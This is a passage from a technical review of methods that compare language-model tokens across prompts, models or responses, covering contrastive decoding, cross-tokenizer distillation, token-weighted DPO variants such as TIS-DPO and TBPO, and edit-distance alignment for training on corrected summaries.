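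Lee and colleagues trace part of the problem to the choice of the second prompt. Removing the passage also means rewriting the instruction that tells the model to use it, so the contrast mixes the effects of both changes. Replacing the passage with an unrelated one lowered the log-probability of the sampled tokens 22 times as much as replacing the instruction with its opposite (the median over the six models). But the instruction mattered mainly when the passage disagreed with the model's memory, which is where a correction is useful.

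Factorized contrastive decoding replaces the instruction and the passage separately, with a contrast strength of 1.0 for the instruction and 0.5 for the passage. At every step it appends the chosen token to all three prompts, so they share the same response prefix. It gained 7.2 points on contradictory passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones. On the ordinary passages, it turned 3.7% of plain sampling's correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 7.1% for context-aware decoding. A shared response prefix makes the subtraction well defined, but how useful the result is depends on what differs between the two prompts.

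### When the cut-off explains the gain

In one case involving image models, the contrast seems to contribute nothing. Models that describe pictures sometimes mention objects that are not there. *Visual contrastive decoding* runs the model on the real picture and on a noisy copy, then subtracts the second output from the first. The noisy copy is meant to bring out guesses based on language alone.

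*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) attributed the reported improvements to two other causes, a shift of the answers in one direction and a cut-off that makes sampling behave like greedy decoding. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) then tested the cut-off without the contrast. The table gives the percentage of captions that mention an object that isn't in the image, so lower is better.

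| Decoding | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Cut-off alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Adding the contrast to the cut-off made all three models worse. Replacing the contrast with random noise of a similar size improved LLaVA's figure from 57.2 to 51.4. Because the noise was small, this condition is close to using the cut-off alone, and the result confirms that the real contrast was harmful.

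Bendre and colleagues also looked at yes-or-no questions about whether a picture contains an object. When LLaVA wrongly answered "yes", visual contrastive decoding pushed it further towards "yes" in 96.5% of cases. The model's activations contained the right information about the object, but so did its activations for the noisy picture, so the subtraction largely cancelled that information. This analysis covers one model and one benchmark.

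These findings do not carry over to long, open-ended text, where Li, Holtzman and colleagues found that greedy decoding did very badly. Captions are short, and greedy decoding handles them well, so anything that makes sampling greedier looks like an improvement. Results for audio models fall in between. In *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared four versions of contrastive decoding and found that it reliably corrected models that claimed to hear no audio or guessed when unsure, but was relatively poor at correcting faulty reasoning and confident mistakes.

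### Different tokenizers

Contrastive decoding requires both models to use the same list of tokens, which is one reason to take them from the same family. If their tokenizers differ, the models have different candidate tokens and their indices don't match, as in the earlier ammonium nitrate example.

Most work on this problem comes from on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes a response and a teacher model scores it. Suppose the student splits "in 1989." into "in", "1989" and ".", while the teacher splits it into "in", "198", "9" and ".". Matching tokens by index would then pair the student's full stop with the teacher's "9" at index 3.

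*SimpleOPD* (2026) matches two tokens only if they contain the same text and follow the same text, so it keeps "in" and the full stop and ignores the year. It leaves out partial overlaps because there is no unique way to divide one teacher token's log-probability among several student tokens, or to merge several into one.

*Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) keeps the year by finding the smallest chunks that begin and end at the same place in both versions. Here the student's "1989" and the teacher's "198" and "9" form one chunk. If the teacher gives its two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, their product, 0.4, can be compared with the student's probability for "1989". *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation* (2026) builds groups from the shared boundaries in the same way and separates one-to-one matches from the rest. *CAST* (2026) also starts from such chunks, spreads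 the teacher's score evenly over the student's tokens, and then regroups them, by default six at a time. If the tokenizers are identical, the matching in *CAST* pairs tokens by index, with none left over.

*CTPD* (2026) extends distillation between models with different tokenizers to preference training, so that a small model can learn from a larger one that has already been trained on preferences. *TokAlign++* (2026) instead changes the student's vocabulary to match the teacher's, then compares two ways of teaching a small Pythia model from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2. Learning from the teacher's probabilities at every token gave results 4.4% higher on average than learning only from sentences. This suggests that token-level comparison is useful when both models read the same text.

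Chunks can correct mismatched token indices in a finished text, but they do not give two models a common set of candidates for the next token. Like GOLD's groups, chunks also require the same text on both sides.

### Two models scoring one training response

The contrast between two models can also guide training. *LightReasoner* (2025) moves the expert–amateur comparison from decoding to training, partly because running two models for every generated token takes a lot of compute. Two preference-training methods use the same idea to weight each token, without comparing the chosen and rejected responses token by token.

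TIS-DPO, from Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, starts with a model $\pi^+$ that favours good responses and a model $\pi^-$ that favours bad ones. Both read the same response. If they give token $t$ the probabilities $p_+^t$ and $p_-^t$, its weight is

$$w^t = \exp\Big(\pm\,\text{clip}\big[\log (p_+^t / p_-^t),\, -0.5,\, 1.5\big]\Big)$$

The sign is positive in the chosen response and negative in the rejected one, and clipping keeps the logarithm between −0.5 and 1.5. If $\pi^+$ gives a token a probability of 0.6 and $\pi^-$ gives it 0.2, the token's weight is 3 in a chosen response and 0.33 in a rejected one. A token that is more probable under $\pi^-$ than under $\pi^+$ gets less weight in a chosen response than in a rejected one. The loss multiplies each token's score by its weight, adds up the weighted scores in each response, corrects for KL divergence as TDPO does, and subtracts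 one total from the other.

This does not depend on a token's position in the other response. But TIS-DPO, like TGDPO, has the side effect that identical openings no longer cancel. If a shared token has a weight of 3 in one response and 0.33 in the other, 2.67 times its score remains in the margin.

Liu and colleagues compared three ways to obtain the two models. One was to give a single model opposite instructions, such as to be a harmless or a harmful assistant. Another was to train one copy on chosen responses and another on rejected ones. The third was to run DPO twice, the second time with the labels swapped. They used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, trained it on safety preferences, and had a classifier judge its answers to prompts designed to elicit harmful content:

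| Method | Safe answers |
|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4% |
| TIS-DPO, opposite instructions | 75.9% |
| TIS-DPO, separately trained models | 89.6% |
| TIS-DPO, DPO in both directions | 96.7% |
| Same method with equal weights | 74.9% |
| Same method with random weights | 21% |

The helpfulness score stayed about the same, at 7.9 for DPO and 8.0 for the best version. The equal-weight result is the most informative because it shows that nearly all of the gain comes from the weights. The random-weight result is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues describe those weights as random numbers between the clipping limits of −0.5 and 1.5, so some would be negative and push training in the wrong direction. The best version needs two complete DPO runs before the main training. TKTO, a later method for unpaired training, uses these weights.

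AlignDistil, from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlignDistil*, brings the contrastive decoding formula into training more directly. It also begins with a DPO model and a reverse DPO model trained on swapped labels. At each prefix it combines their logits into a teacher:

$$z^*(v) = z_{\text{dpo}}(v) + \lambda^t\,\big[z_{\text{dpo}}(v) - z_{\text{rev}}(v)\big]$$

The student then learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. The strength $\lambda^t$ grows with the distance between the two models' distributions at that prefix, so the teacher is almost the same as the DPO model where the two agree and moves further away from the reverse model as they diverge. This stage needs only one response per prompt, either the student's own or the chosen response from the data set.

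Zhang and colleagues present this as equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward taken from the DPO models. The equivalence is only approximate because, as in TDPO, the normalizing constants differ between prefixes. Training on the reward of the whole response would account for which prefixes each token leads to, but matching the teacher token by token does not.

On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, AlignDistil trained on existing responses had a length-controlled win rate of 21.2% on AlpacaEval 2, against 14.4% for DPO. The judge was a Qwen model instead of the usual GPT-4 Turbo, so these figures are not comparable with those from other papers. Zhang and colleagues also tested a constant strength in place of one that varies by token. A constant of 2.0 raised the win rate to 25.2%, but it also raised the average answer length from 2,424 to 4,434. A constant of 1.2 gave an average length of 2,481,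 close to the varying version's, and a win rate of 18.3%, about three points below it. The largest models in these tests had about 1.5 billion parameters.

### The first divergent token

The same problem arises in evaluation when two models write their own responses. *Divergent Token Metrics* (Deiseroth and colleagues, 2023) deals with compressed models, which need less memory than the originals but may behave slightly differently. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts a given text, can miss these small differences. Deiseroth and colleagues propose comparing the tokens that the original and compressed models choose when both use greedy decoding from the same prefix. The *first divergent token* is the first position where their choices differ, and a second measure is the share of positions where they differ.

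Up to and including the first divergent token, both models are continuing the same text, so the comparison is fair. After it, they are continuing different texts. Suppose the original model writes "The museum opened in 1961." and a compressed version writes "It opened in 1961." If each word and the full stop count as tokens, the sentences match at no index, although both give the correct year. If another compressed version writes "The museum opened in 1916.", it matches the original at five of six indices but gets the year wrong. The first version diverges at token 1 and the second at token 5, so the first divergence shows that behaviour changed but not whether it got worse.

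The share of divergent tokens remains meaningful if the compressed model processes the original model's response instead of generating its own. At each position, the compressed model predicts the next token from the original model's preceding text. The two models then share a prefix again, as in contrastive decoding, but the comparison no longer shows how the compressed model would continue from its own earlier tokens.

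### Pairs that branch from one prefix

Researchers can build a pair of responses to diverge at a chosen point, rather than look for that point in two finished responses. Abdin, Aneja and colleagues (2024) do this in the *Phi-4 Technical Report*, on a Microsoft language model. They argue that comparing the next-token probabilities of two texts is not very meaningful once the texts have diverged, and that the useful signal is in the first tokens after the split. This goes too far as a criticism of DPO, since the prefix values cancel in its totals, but much of DPO's update does go to tokens that had no effect on whether the answer was right.

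Their method, *pivotal token search*, looks for the tokens that did have an effect. It takes a solution to a problem with a checkable answer and estimates the chance of success at different points by sampling many continuations from each and counting how many reach the right answer. Where the chance changes sharply across a stretch of text, the search splits the stretch and repeats the test until it narrows the change to a single token.

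Suppose the chance of success after a certain prefix is 50%. It rises to 80% if the next token is "multiply" and falls to 20% if it is "add". The training pair then uses the original prompt plus this prefix as its prompt, "multiply" as the chosen response and "add" as the rejected response. Because each response is a single token, comparing them at the same index gives the same number as comparing their totals, so it doesn't matter which comparison is used. The method needs an automatic check for correct answers and many samples for each solution it searches.

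*Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) branches at a reasoning step instead of a token. The method finds the first wrong step in a model's solution, keeps the correct steps before it, and has the model generate continuations from there until one reaches the right answer. The first step of that continuation becomes the chosen response, and the wrong step becomes the rejected one. For a problem about 3 boxes of 12 pens with 5 pens given away, both responses would begin with "3 × 12 = 36". The chosen step might then be "36 − 5 = 31" and the rejected one "36 + 5 = 41".

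The two steps can differ in length and wording, and only their first differing tokens follow exactly the same text. Step-DPO therefore adds up the token scores within each step before subtracting. Neither step ends the response, so each sum still includes the value of an unfinished prefix. That was a fault when a method cut two whole responses off at the same index, but here the label compares those values, since one step leads towards a correct answer and the other away from it. With about 10,000 such pairs, Lai and colleagues report a gain of nearly 3 percentage points on the MATH competition problems for models with more than 70 billion parameters.

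### Video pairs with matching timelines

Two videos can be matched for longer than two texts can. In preference training for video models, people usually compare two clips generated from separate random noise. The clips may show different movements, so the third second of one has no natural counterpart in the other. Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) also found in *DenseDPO* that people tended to prefer clips with little motion because these have fewer visible faults, so a model trained on such labels learns to avoid movement.

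DenseDPO makes both clips from the same real video. It adds enough noise to two copies to remove the details but not the overall movement, then has the model restore each copy. The results follow a similar course but differ locally, so a person can compare them one short segment at a time. One clip may be better at the start and the other at the end, which a single label for the whole clip would not show. With a third of the labelled data, DenseDPO produced much better motion than ordinary DPO and matched it in visual quality and prompt following.

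The shared source video aligns the segments, since each has a fixed place in time. They do not have a shared prefix in the strict sense, because their earlier frames are not identical. An extra detail in one frame does not push the later frames back, unlike an extra word in a sentence, which moves every word after it.

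## The view that same-index comparison works with a correction

Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), which Nguyen and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compares two responses index by index even after their prefixes differ. It estimates the leftover prefix terms at every index and corrects for them, whereas Zhu and colleagues drop them. This correction makes TBPO the strongest case for same-index comparison.

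### A preference at every index

The Bradley–Terry model normally compares two whole responses. Nguyen and colleagues apply it to token $t$ of the chosen response and token $t$ of the rejected one, each scored after its own prefix:

$$P(y_c^t \succ y_r^t) = \sigma\big(S_c^t - S_r^t\big)$$

One label on a pair of responses thus becomes a series of comparisons, and the chosen response's token counts as the winner in each.

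TBPO has two versions, which differ in the score $S$. TBPO-Q uses the token's reward plus the reward to be expected if the reference model writes the rest, $Q^t = r^t + V_{\text{ref}}^{t+1}$. TBPO-A uses the advantage, $A^t = Q^t - V_{\text{ref}}^t$, which subtracts the value of the prefix before the token. The derivation of TDPO by Zeng and colleagues expresses both through the token score:

$$Q^t = \beta s^t + \beta \log Z^t, \qquad A^t = \beta s^t + \beta K^t$$

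Here $Z^t$ is the normalizing constant at that prefix, and $K^t$ is the KL divergence there from the reference model to the best model. Substituting either one into the Bradley–Terry formula gives

$$P(y_c^t \succ y_r^t) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[s_c^t - s_r^t - \log w^t]\big)$$

The correction weight $w^t$ depends on the two prefixes but not on the two tokens that follow them. In TBPO-Q, $\log w^t = \log Z_r^t - \log Z_c^t$. In TBPO-A, $\log w^t = K_r^t - K_c^t$. If the prefixes are identical, $w^t = 1$ and the correction has no effect. If the chosen prefix is already more promising, TBPO-Q's weight falls below 1 and the update shrinks, so that the current token isn't credited with a lead that came from earlier tokens.

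TBPO-Q compares the expected rewards after each token, while TBPO-A compares how much each token changes the expected reward. Suppose the chosen prefix has an expected reward of 1.5 and its next token leaves that unchanged, while the rejected prefix has an expected reward of 0.2 and its next token raises it to 0.6. TBPO-Q compares 1.5 with 0.6 and gives the chosen side a 71% chance of winning. TBPO-A compares a gain of 0 with a gain of 0.4 and gives the chosen side a 40% chance. The training label favours the chosen token in both cases.

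Nguyen and colleagues describe the two versions as different estimates of the same correction. But $\beta \log Z^t$ equals $V_{\text{ref}}^t + \beta K^t$, so the two corrections differ by the gap between the prefix values:

$$\beta \log w_Q^t - \beta \log w_A^t = V_{\text{ref},r}^t - V_{\text{ref},c}^t$$

They agree only when the prefixes are equally valuable, and a gap in prefix value was the reason for having a correction.

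### Estimating the correction

Since nobody can compute $Z^t$ exactly, TBPO-Q adds a small neural network that takes the language model's last hidden layer as input and predicts $\log Z^t$. Its gradients don't flow into the language model, so training it doesn't change the language model's weights. Nguyen and colleagues give the network's size and optimizer but no separate training target. If the network is trained on the preference loss, it can lower that loss by distinguishing chosen prefixes from rejected ones, whether or not its output is close to $\log Z^t$.

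TBPO-A needs a KL divergence, which it estimates from a single token sampled from the reference model. The estimate is $q - 1 - \log q$, where $q$ is the token's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the reference model. If those probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2, $q$ is 1.5 and the estimate is $0.5 - 0.41$, or about 0.09. Over many tokens sampled from the reference model, the average estimate approaches the divergence from the reference model to the model in training. The model in training is used in place of the best model, which is unknown.

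The extra work is modest. On four H100 processors, DPO took 1 hour 52 minutes, TDPO 2 hours 29, TBPO-A 2 hours 38 and TBPO-Q 2 hours 52. TIS-DPO, including its two auxiliary models, took 5 hours 40.

### The loss at each index

The loss comes from a method for whole responses called BPO. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, treat preference training as the estimation of odds. They write $R = e^{-\beta M}$ for the model's odds against the chosen response and prove that a whole family of losses in $R$ has the same best model as DPO. DPO's own loss is the member $\log(1+R)$. TBPO moves $R$ to the individual index,

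$$R^t = e^{-\beta\,(s_c^t - s_r^t - \log w^t)}$$

and, with the settings that Nguyen and colleagues chose, uses another member of the family:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TBPO}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{R^t + \log R^t}{4}, \qquad T = \min(|y_c|, |y_r|)$$

The average leaves out the tail of the longer response, which could affect the results regardless of the pairing.

Before dividing by $T$, TBPO pushes the chosen token in each pair up and the rejected one down with strength $\beta(1+R^t)/4$. Without a correction, $R^t$ is 1 at the start of training, so the push is $0.5\beta$, the same as in DPO. As the model learns to rank the pair correctly, DPO's push fades towards zero, but TBPO's never falls below $0.25\beta$. The correction can therefore at most halve the push on the next token, however large the chosen prefix's head start.

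The formula also shows how much the pairing matters. Nguyen and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, which keeps $R^t$ close to 1 unless the corrected difference is very large. In the earlier three-token example, where a logistic loss with $\beta = 1$ put 75% of the update on one mismatched pair, TBPO's loss without a correction would put 37% on that pair and 32% on each of the others. With weights this even, the loss is close to a plain sum of differences, which is the same under any pairing. For TBPO-A, that sum is TDPO's margin, cut off at the end of the shorter response. Index pairing in TBPO may therefore do both less harm and less good than the design suggests.

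### Results on two models

Nguyen and colleagues took Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B models already fine-tuned on example answers and trained them for one pass over versions of the UltraFeedback preference data. The table shows average scores on six benchmarks of common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness and mathematics.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 63.82 | 55.59 |
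| BPO | 65.72 | 58.29 |
| DPO | 66.24 | 59.30 |
| TIS-DPO | 66.82 | 59.66 |
| TDPO | 67.91 | 58.41 |
| TBPO, correction fixed at 1 | 68.37 | not tested |
| TBPO-Q | 70.38 | 60.95 |
| TBPO-A | 70.50 | 60.73 |

On Llama, TBPO-A's lead over TDPO comes mainly from three tests. It scored 5 points higher on ARC (science questions), 4 higher on GSM8K (math word problems) and 3 higher on Winogrande (common sense). TDPO scored higher on HellaSwag, which also tests common sense. On Mistral, TBPO-Q leads TIS-DPO by only 1.3 points, and almost two thirds of that lead comes from GSM8K.

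If the six tests are independent, their standard errors imply a standard error of about 0.5 points for each average. The lead over TDPO on Llama is much larger than this. Uncorrected TBPO leads TDPO by 0.46 points, which is smaller than this error, so same-index comparison without the correction has no clear advantage over a method that compares totals. These errors account for the choice of test questions but not for differences between training runs.

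The correction adds about two points, roughly half of TBPO's total gain over DPO. This gain is puzzling in TBPO-A, where a difference of 1 between the KL divergences at two prefixes changes the push on a token pair only from $0.5\beta$ to about $0.48\beta$ or $0.53\beta$. That reweighting seems too weak to add two points. Gradients flowing through the KL estimate, as in TDPO, would be a more plausible cause, and so would chance differences between runs.

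BPO ought to be the most useful baseline, since it applies the same family of losses to whole responses. But Nguyen and colleagues had to write their own implementation, and it scored below DPO on both models. In Kim and colleagues' original experiments, Mistral's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 19.1% with BPO and 15.1% with DPO. The benchmarks are different, so the results don't contradict each other, but a weak implementation of BPO would exaggerate the benefit of applying the loss at each index.

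To test robustness to bad labels, Nguyen and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 10% of the training pairs. The Llama averages fell to 67.47 for TBPO-Q and 67.63 for TBPO-A, still above DPO but slightly below TDPO when those two were trained on clean labels. The drop of almost three points is larger than the drop from removing the correction. They did not train the other methods on the swapped labels, so it's unclear whether TBPO tolerates noise better than those methods.

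Judge models also preferred TBPO's answers. On 200 prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data, each method's Llama model competed against the answer that human labellers had preferred:

| Method | Win rate, DeepSeek-V3 as judge | Win rate, Llama 3 70B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 86.5% | 91.5% |
| DPO | 87.5% | 86.2% |
| TIS-DPO | 88.0% | 92.3% |
| TDPO | 90.5% | 90.3% |
| TBPO-Q | 95.5% | 95.5% |
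| TBPO-A | 96.0% | 98.0% |

On MT-Bench, TBPO-Q had win rates of 73% and 77% against DPO with two judges, and 66% and 68% against TDPO. The judges agreed on 90% of individual answers, although they ranked the weaker methods differently. TBPO's answers were shorter than the other methods', so a preference for longer answers can't explain its lead. TBPO-Q also did best on Reddit summaries, a task it wasn't trained on.

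### The defence: growing prefixes

At index $t$, Nguyen and colleagues compare everything the two responses contain up to that point, rather than isolated tokens, to encourage "progressively better substrings". This is their reply to the objection that a label on a whole response gives no information about its fifth token. A good partial solution makes a good continuation easier, and they think this explains why the gains are largest on reasoning tasks, where one wrong early step can ruin the rest. They describe TBPO as a surrogate for the whole-response preference and do not assume that better local choices are always enough.

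Among training pairs with the same two openings of $t$ tokens, let $P$ be the share in which the response with the first opening is chosen. The average loss at index $t$ is lowest when $R^t = (1-P)/P$. Training therefore fits the odds that a response is the preferred one, given its first $t$ tokens and those of the other response.

There is evidence that the opening of a response predicts its preference label. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, trained reward models on truncated responses from preference data. On UltraFeedback, accuracy averaged over four criteria was 88% with either full responses or their first halves, 86% with the first 30%, and 71% with the first 10%. DPO on the first halves gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a length-controlled win rate of 25.2%, compared with 24.9% for full responses. With only the first quarter, the win rate fell to 21.1%, slightly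 below the model's 21.5% before DPO.

These results support learning from partial responses, but not pairing by index. Qi and colleagues cut each response to a fraction of its own length and compared totals. Their figures also suggest that the earliest tokens predict the label much less well than the first half does. TBPO, however, treats the chosen side as the winner from the first differing token onwards and gives every index equal weight in the average.

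Whether the prefix argument works also depends on the version of TBPO. Suppose answers beginning "Yes" beat answers beginning "No" in 90% of pairs, and nothing after the first word matters. At index 2, the "Yes" answer is still the chosen one in 90% of pairs, so the loss pulls the corrected difference towards odds of nine to one, even though the second words had no effect on which answer won. TBPO-Q can handle this because its baseline can account for the higher value of the "Yes" prefix without crediting the second words. TBPO-A has no term for a prefix's value, so some of the credit for "Yes" can go to whichever second words followed it in the training data.

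### A gap in the proof

Nguyen and colleagues prove that, with a sufficiently flexible model, matching the odds at each index recovers the best token-by-token model. The proof links individual steps to longer openings by defining the probability that one opening beats another as the product of the step probabilities:

$$P(y_c^{\le t} \succ y_r^{\le t}) = \prod_{i=1}^{t} P(y_c^i \succ y_r^i)$$

Multiplying the per-step probabilities does not give a valid preference probability. With two steps at 0.5 each, the chosen opening beats the rejected one with probability 0.25, and the reverse also has probability 0.25. These add up to only 0.5 because the product leaves out cases in which each response wins one step. The product also becomes tiny for long responses. If the chosen response has a 90% chance of winning at each of 100 steps, the formula gives it a 0.003% chance of being preferred overall.

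The optimality proof relies on the probability of the reverse order also being a product. It multiplies the odds from each step and treats the result as the odds between the two openings. In the two-step example, the step odds multiply to 1. But a two-way preference requires the reverse probability to be one minus the forward one, as in Kim and colleagues' corresponding proof for BPO. The odds against the chosen opening would then be 0.75/0.25, or 3.

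The conclusion can hold without the product. If the model matches the right odds for every pair of prefixes and every pair of next tokens, then keeping the rejected side fixed and varying the chosen token determines the relative probabilities of all the tokens that could follow the chosen prefix. Those tokens' probabilities must add up to one, so their ratios determine their values.

Repairing the definition instead leads back to totals. Dividing the product by the sum of the two products, one for each order, makes the probabilities add up to one:

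$$\frac{\prod_i P(y_c^i \succ y_r^i)}{\prod_i P(y_c^i \succ y_r^i) + \prod_i P(y_r^i \succ y_c^i)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_i (S_c^i - S_r^i)\Big)$$

This is an ordinary Bradley–Terry comparison of two sums, which is the kind of model that TBPO was meant to replace.

A harder problem is in the theorem that turns the ideal objective, which contains unknown preference probabilities, into a loss that training can compute. Kim and colleagues remove these probabilities by swapping the names of the winner and the loser, which is valid for whole responses because both answer the same prompt. Nguyen and colleagues make the same swap at step $t$, when the two prefixes already differ. The average weights each ordered pair of prefixes by which one was winning, and swapping the names changes that weight, so the step is generally valid only for the first token.

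In the "Yes" and "No" example, TBPO-A's own model gives the second words even odds, since neither improves on its prefix, but the computed loss pulls them towards nine to one. TBPO-Q scores the whole opening, so its model also gives nine to one, which matches its loss here. The theory therefore favours TBPO-Q, but the experiments show no meaningful difference between the two.

### What the correction cannot repair

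At best, the correction accounts for a difference in value between the two prefixes. It is the same for a given pair of prefixes, whatever tokens come next. In the earlier example of "the answer is 12" and "so the answer is 12", the correction at index 4 can account for any difference in value between "the answer is" and "so the answer", but the loss still raises the probability of "12" in one response and lowers the probability of "is" in the other.

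Nguyen and colleagues give two solutions to the same problem that show how large such mismatches can be. A serum makes a person grow an arm every three days and a leg every five, and the question is how many limbs appear in fifteen days. TBPO's model divides 15 by 3 and by 5 and adds the results to get 8. The baseline counts up through the days ("After three days", "After six days") and also gets 8. If these two solutions formed a training pair, most indices would compare part of a division with part of a count.

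One can argue that the tokens need not have matching roles, because TBPO-Q compares expected rewards, and one unfinished solution can be more promising than another even if they have no step in common. With exact values, "so the answer is" would have about the same value as "the answer is 12", because 12 is about to follow, and the mismatch in roles would do no harm. But this argument would equally justify comparing token 4 with token 9, so it allows same-index comparison without giving a reason to prefer it. It also depends on accurate prefix values, which TBPO has to estimate from a small network or a single sampled token.

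The reported experiments don't include a control that could settle whether position matters. Fixing the correction at 1 leaves the pairing unchanged. Comparing TBPO with DPO or BPO changes the pairing along with the cut-off, the averaging and where the loss applies.

One control would keep the first $T$ tokens of both responses, with their own prefixes and prefix terms, but shuffle which chosen token is compared with which rejected token. If the Llama average stayed near 70.4, the gain would not come from matching indices, whereas a fall towards DPO's 66.2 would mean that position matters. A milder test would pair token $t$ of one response with token $t+5$ of the other. If shuffling lowered the average but this small shift did not, the rough stage a response has reached would matter rather than the exact index. Shuffling would probably change little unless the learned corrections are large,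 because TBPO's loss is close to a plain sum when $\beta$ is 0.1.

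## Aligning responses by edit distance

A person comparing "the answer is 12" with "so the answer is 12" would set "so" aside and match the rest. *Edit alignment* does this automatically by finding the smallest set of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Several preference methods use it to locate the tokens that a correction changed and give those tokens a different weight in training.

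### A precedent in machine translation

Translation researchers dealt with the one-word shift before DPO existed. A *non-autoregressive* translation model saves time by predicting every word of a sentence at once, so no prediction depends on the words before it. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, sums the negative log-probability of the correct word at each position. *Aligned Cross Entropy for Non-Autoregressive Machine Translation* (Ghazvininejad, Karpukhin and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the correct translation is "it tastes pretty good though" and the model's top predictions are "but", "it", "tastes", "delicious" and "so". The model gets "it tastes" right but one position late, so the loss is high at each of the first three positions.

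Aligned Cross Entropy finds the alignment with the lowest loss and trains on it. It builds the alignment from three operations. It can compare a target word with a prediction. It can skip a prediction, which adds little loss if the model gave a blank a high probability there. It can also skip a target word by scoring it against a prediction already in use, usually with a higher penalty. In the example, it skips "but" and matches "it" and "tastes" one position later, so the loss comes mainly from the extra "but" and the missing "pretty".

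Across six translation tasks, this raised BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with reference translations, by an average of 5.2 points. For English to German, the score rose from 18.1 to 23.5, closing a little over half the gap to the 27.6 of an ordinary model that generates one word at a time. Training took about 1.2 times as long.

The size of that gain reveals little about preference training. A model that writes from left to right scores each token given the ones before it, so a shift within one response does no harm. After "so the answer is", it can give "12" a high probability at index 5 as easily as at index 4. Misalignment is a problem only when a method compares two responses.

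Aligned Cross Entropy also keeps matches in order, so they never cross. *Non-Monotonic Latent Alignments for CTC-Based Non-Autoregressive Machine Translation* (2022) extends the alignment to allow crossings, because translation often moves words across a whole sentence. Order-agnostic cross entropy, the starting point of *ngram-OAXE* (2022), computes the loss against whichever ordering of the target words best fits the predictions. The preference methods below all keep matches in order.

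### Filling in the table

*Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023) illustrates edit alignment with a line from a medical note. The model wrote "patient takes one aspirin daily", and the corrected version is "patient doesn't want to take aspirin".

The algorithm fills in a table with the words of one text down the side and the words of the other along the top. Each cell holds the smallest number of edits that turns the words so far on the left into the words so far on top. There are three ways to reach a cell:

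- from the left, by inserting a word, which adds 1
- from above, by deleting a word, which adds 1
- from the upper left, which adds 0 if the two words are the same and 1 if one replaces the other

The cell takes the smallest result.

| | (start) | patient | doesn't | want | to | take | aspirin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | **0** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| patient | 1 | **0** | **1** | **2** | 3 | 4 | 5 |
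| takes | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | **3** | 4 | 5 |
| one | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | **4** | 5 |
| aspirin | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | **4** |
| daily | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | **5** |

The bottom right cell gives the edit distance, which is 5. To recover the edits, the algorithm walks back from that cell to the start, each time to a cell that could have produced the current number. The bold cells mark one such route. Read forwards, it keeps "patient", inserts "doesn't" and "want", replaces "takes" with "to" and "one" with "take", keeps "aspirin" and deletes "daily". For training, only the labels matter:

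| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's version | patient | takes | one | aspirin | daily | |
| Label | kept | changed | changed | kept | changed | |
| Corrected version | patient | doesn't | want | to | take | aspirin |
| Label | kept | changed | changed | changed | changed | kept |

Other routes also take five edits, and some of them don't match "aspirin". For example, the same-index pairing keeps "patient", makes four substitutions and inserts "aspirin" at the end. The number of edits therefore can't show whether the correction kept the drug's name. Yao and colleagues use the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, which biologists developed for comparing protein sequences and which can also add points for matches. If each match adds one point and each edit subtracts one, the route in the table scores −3 and the same-index pairing −4, so "aspirin" stays matched.

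For responses of 80 and 200 tokens, the table has about 16,000 cells, and filling them takes a trivial amount of compute compared with running a language model.

### Training on corrected medical notes

The method of Yao and colleagues, SALT, turns these labels into a training loss. It doesn't subtract the score of one matched token from the score of the other. The alignment only decides whether training should raise or lower the probability of each token, given that token's own prefix. Here $p$ is that probability:

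| Tokens | Stated aim | Loss as printed |
|---|---|---|
| Kept words, in both versions | Raise $p$ | $-\log p$ |
| Words that the editor deleted or replaced | Lower $p$ | $-\log(1-p)$ |
| Words that the editor added | Raise $p$ | $-\log(1-p)$ |

The last row is inconsistent. The *unlikelihood* loss $-\log(1-p)$ falls as a word becomes less probable, so with a positive weight it would teach the model to avoid the editor's additions. An appendix gives the changed words in the model's version a weight of −1. A negative weight reverses the effect of the loss, which would fix the problem if it applied to the added words, but here it makes the deleted words more likely.

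The printed equation is probably a mistake, since the paper describes its experiments as using ordinary likelihood training on the whole corrected version. *SYNFAC-EDIT* (Mishra, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by an overlapping team, also gives the added words a log-likelihood term, but its printed formula has a different sign error. It subtracts $\log(1-p)$ for the rejected summary's unmatched words and then negates the whole sum, so minimizing the loss makes those words more likely unless their weight is negative. Anyone reimplementing SALT should follow the stated aims rather than the printed equation.

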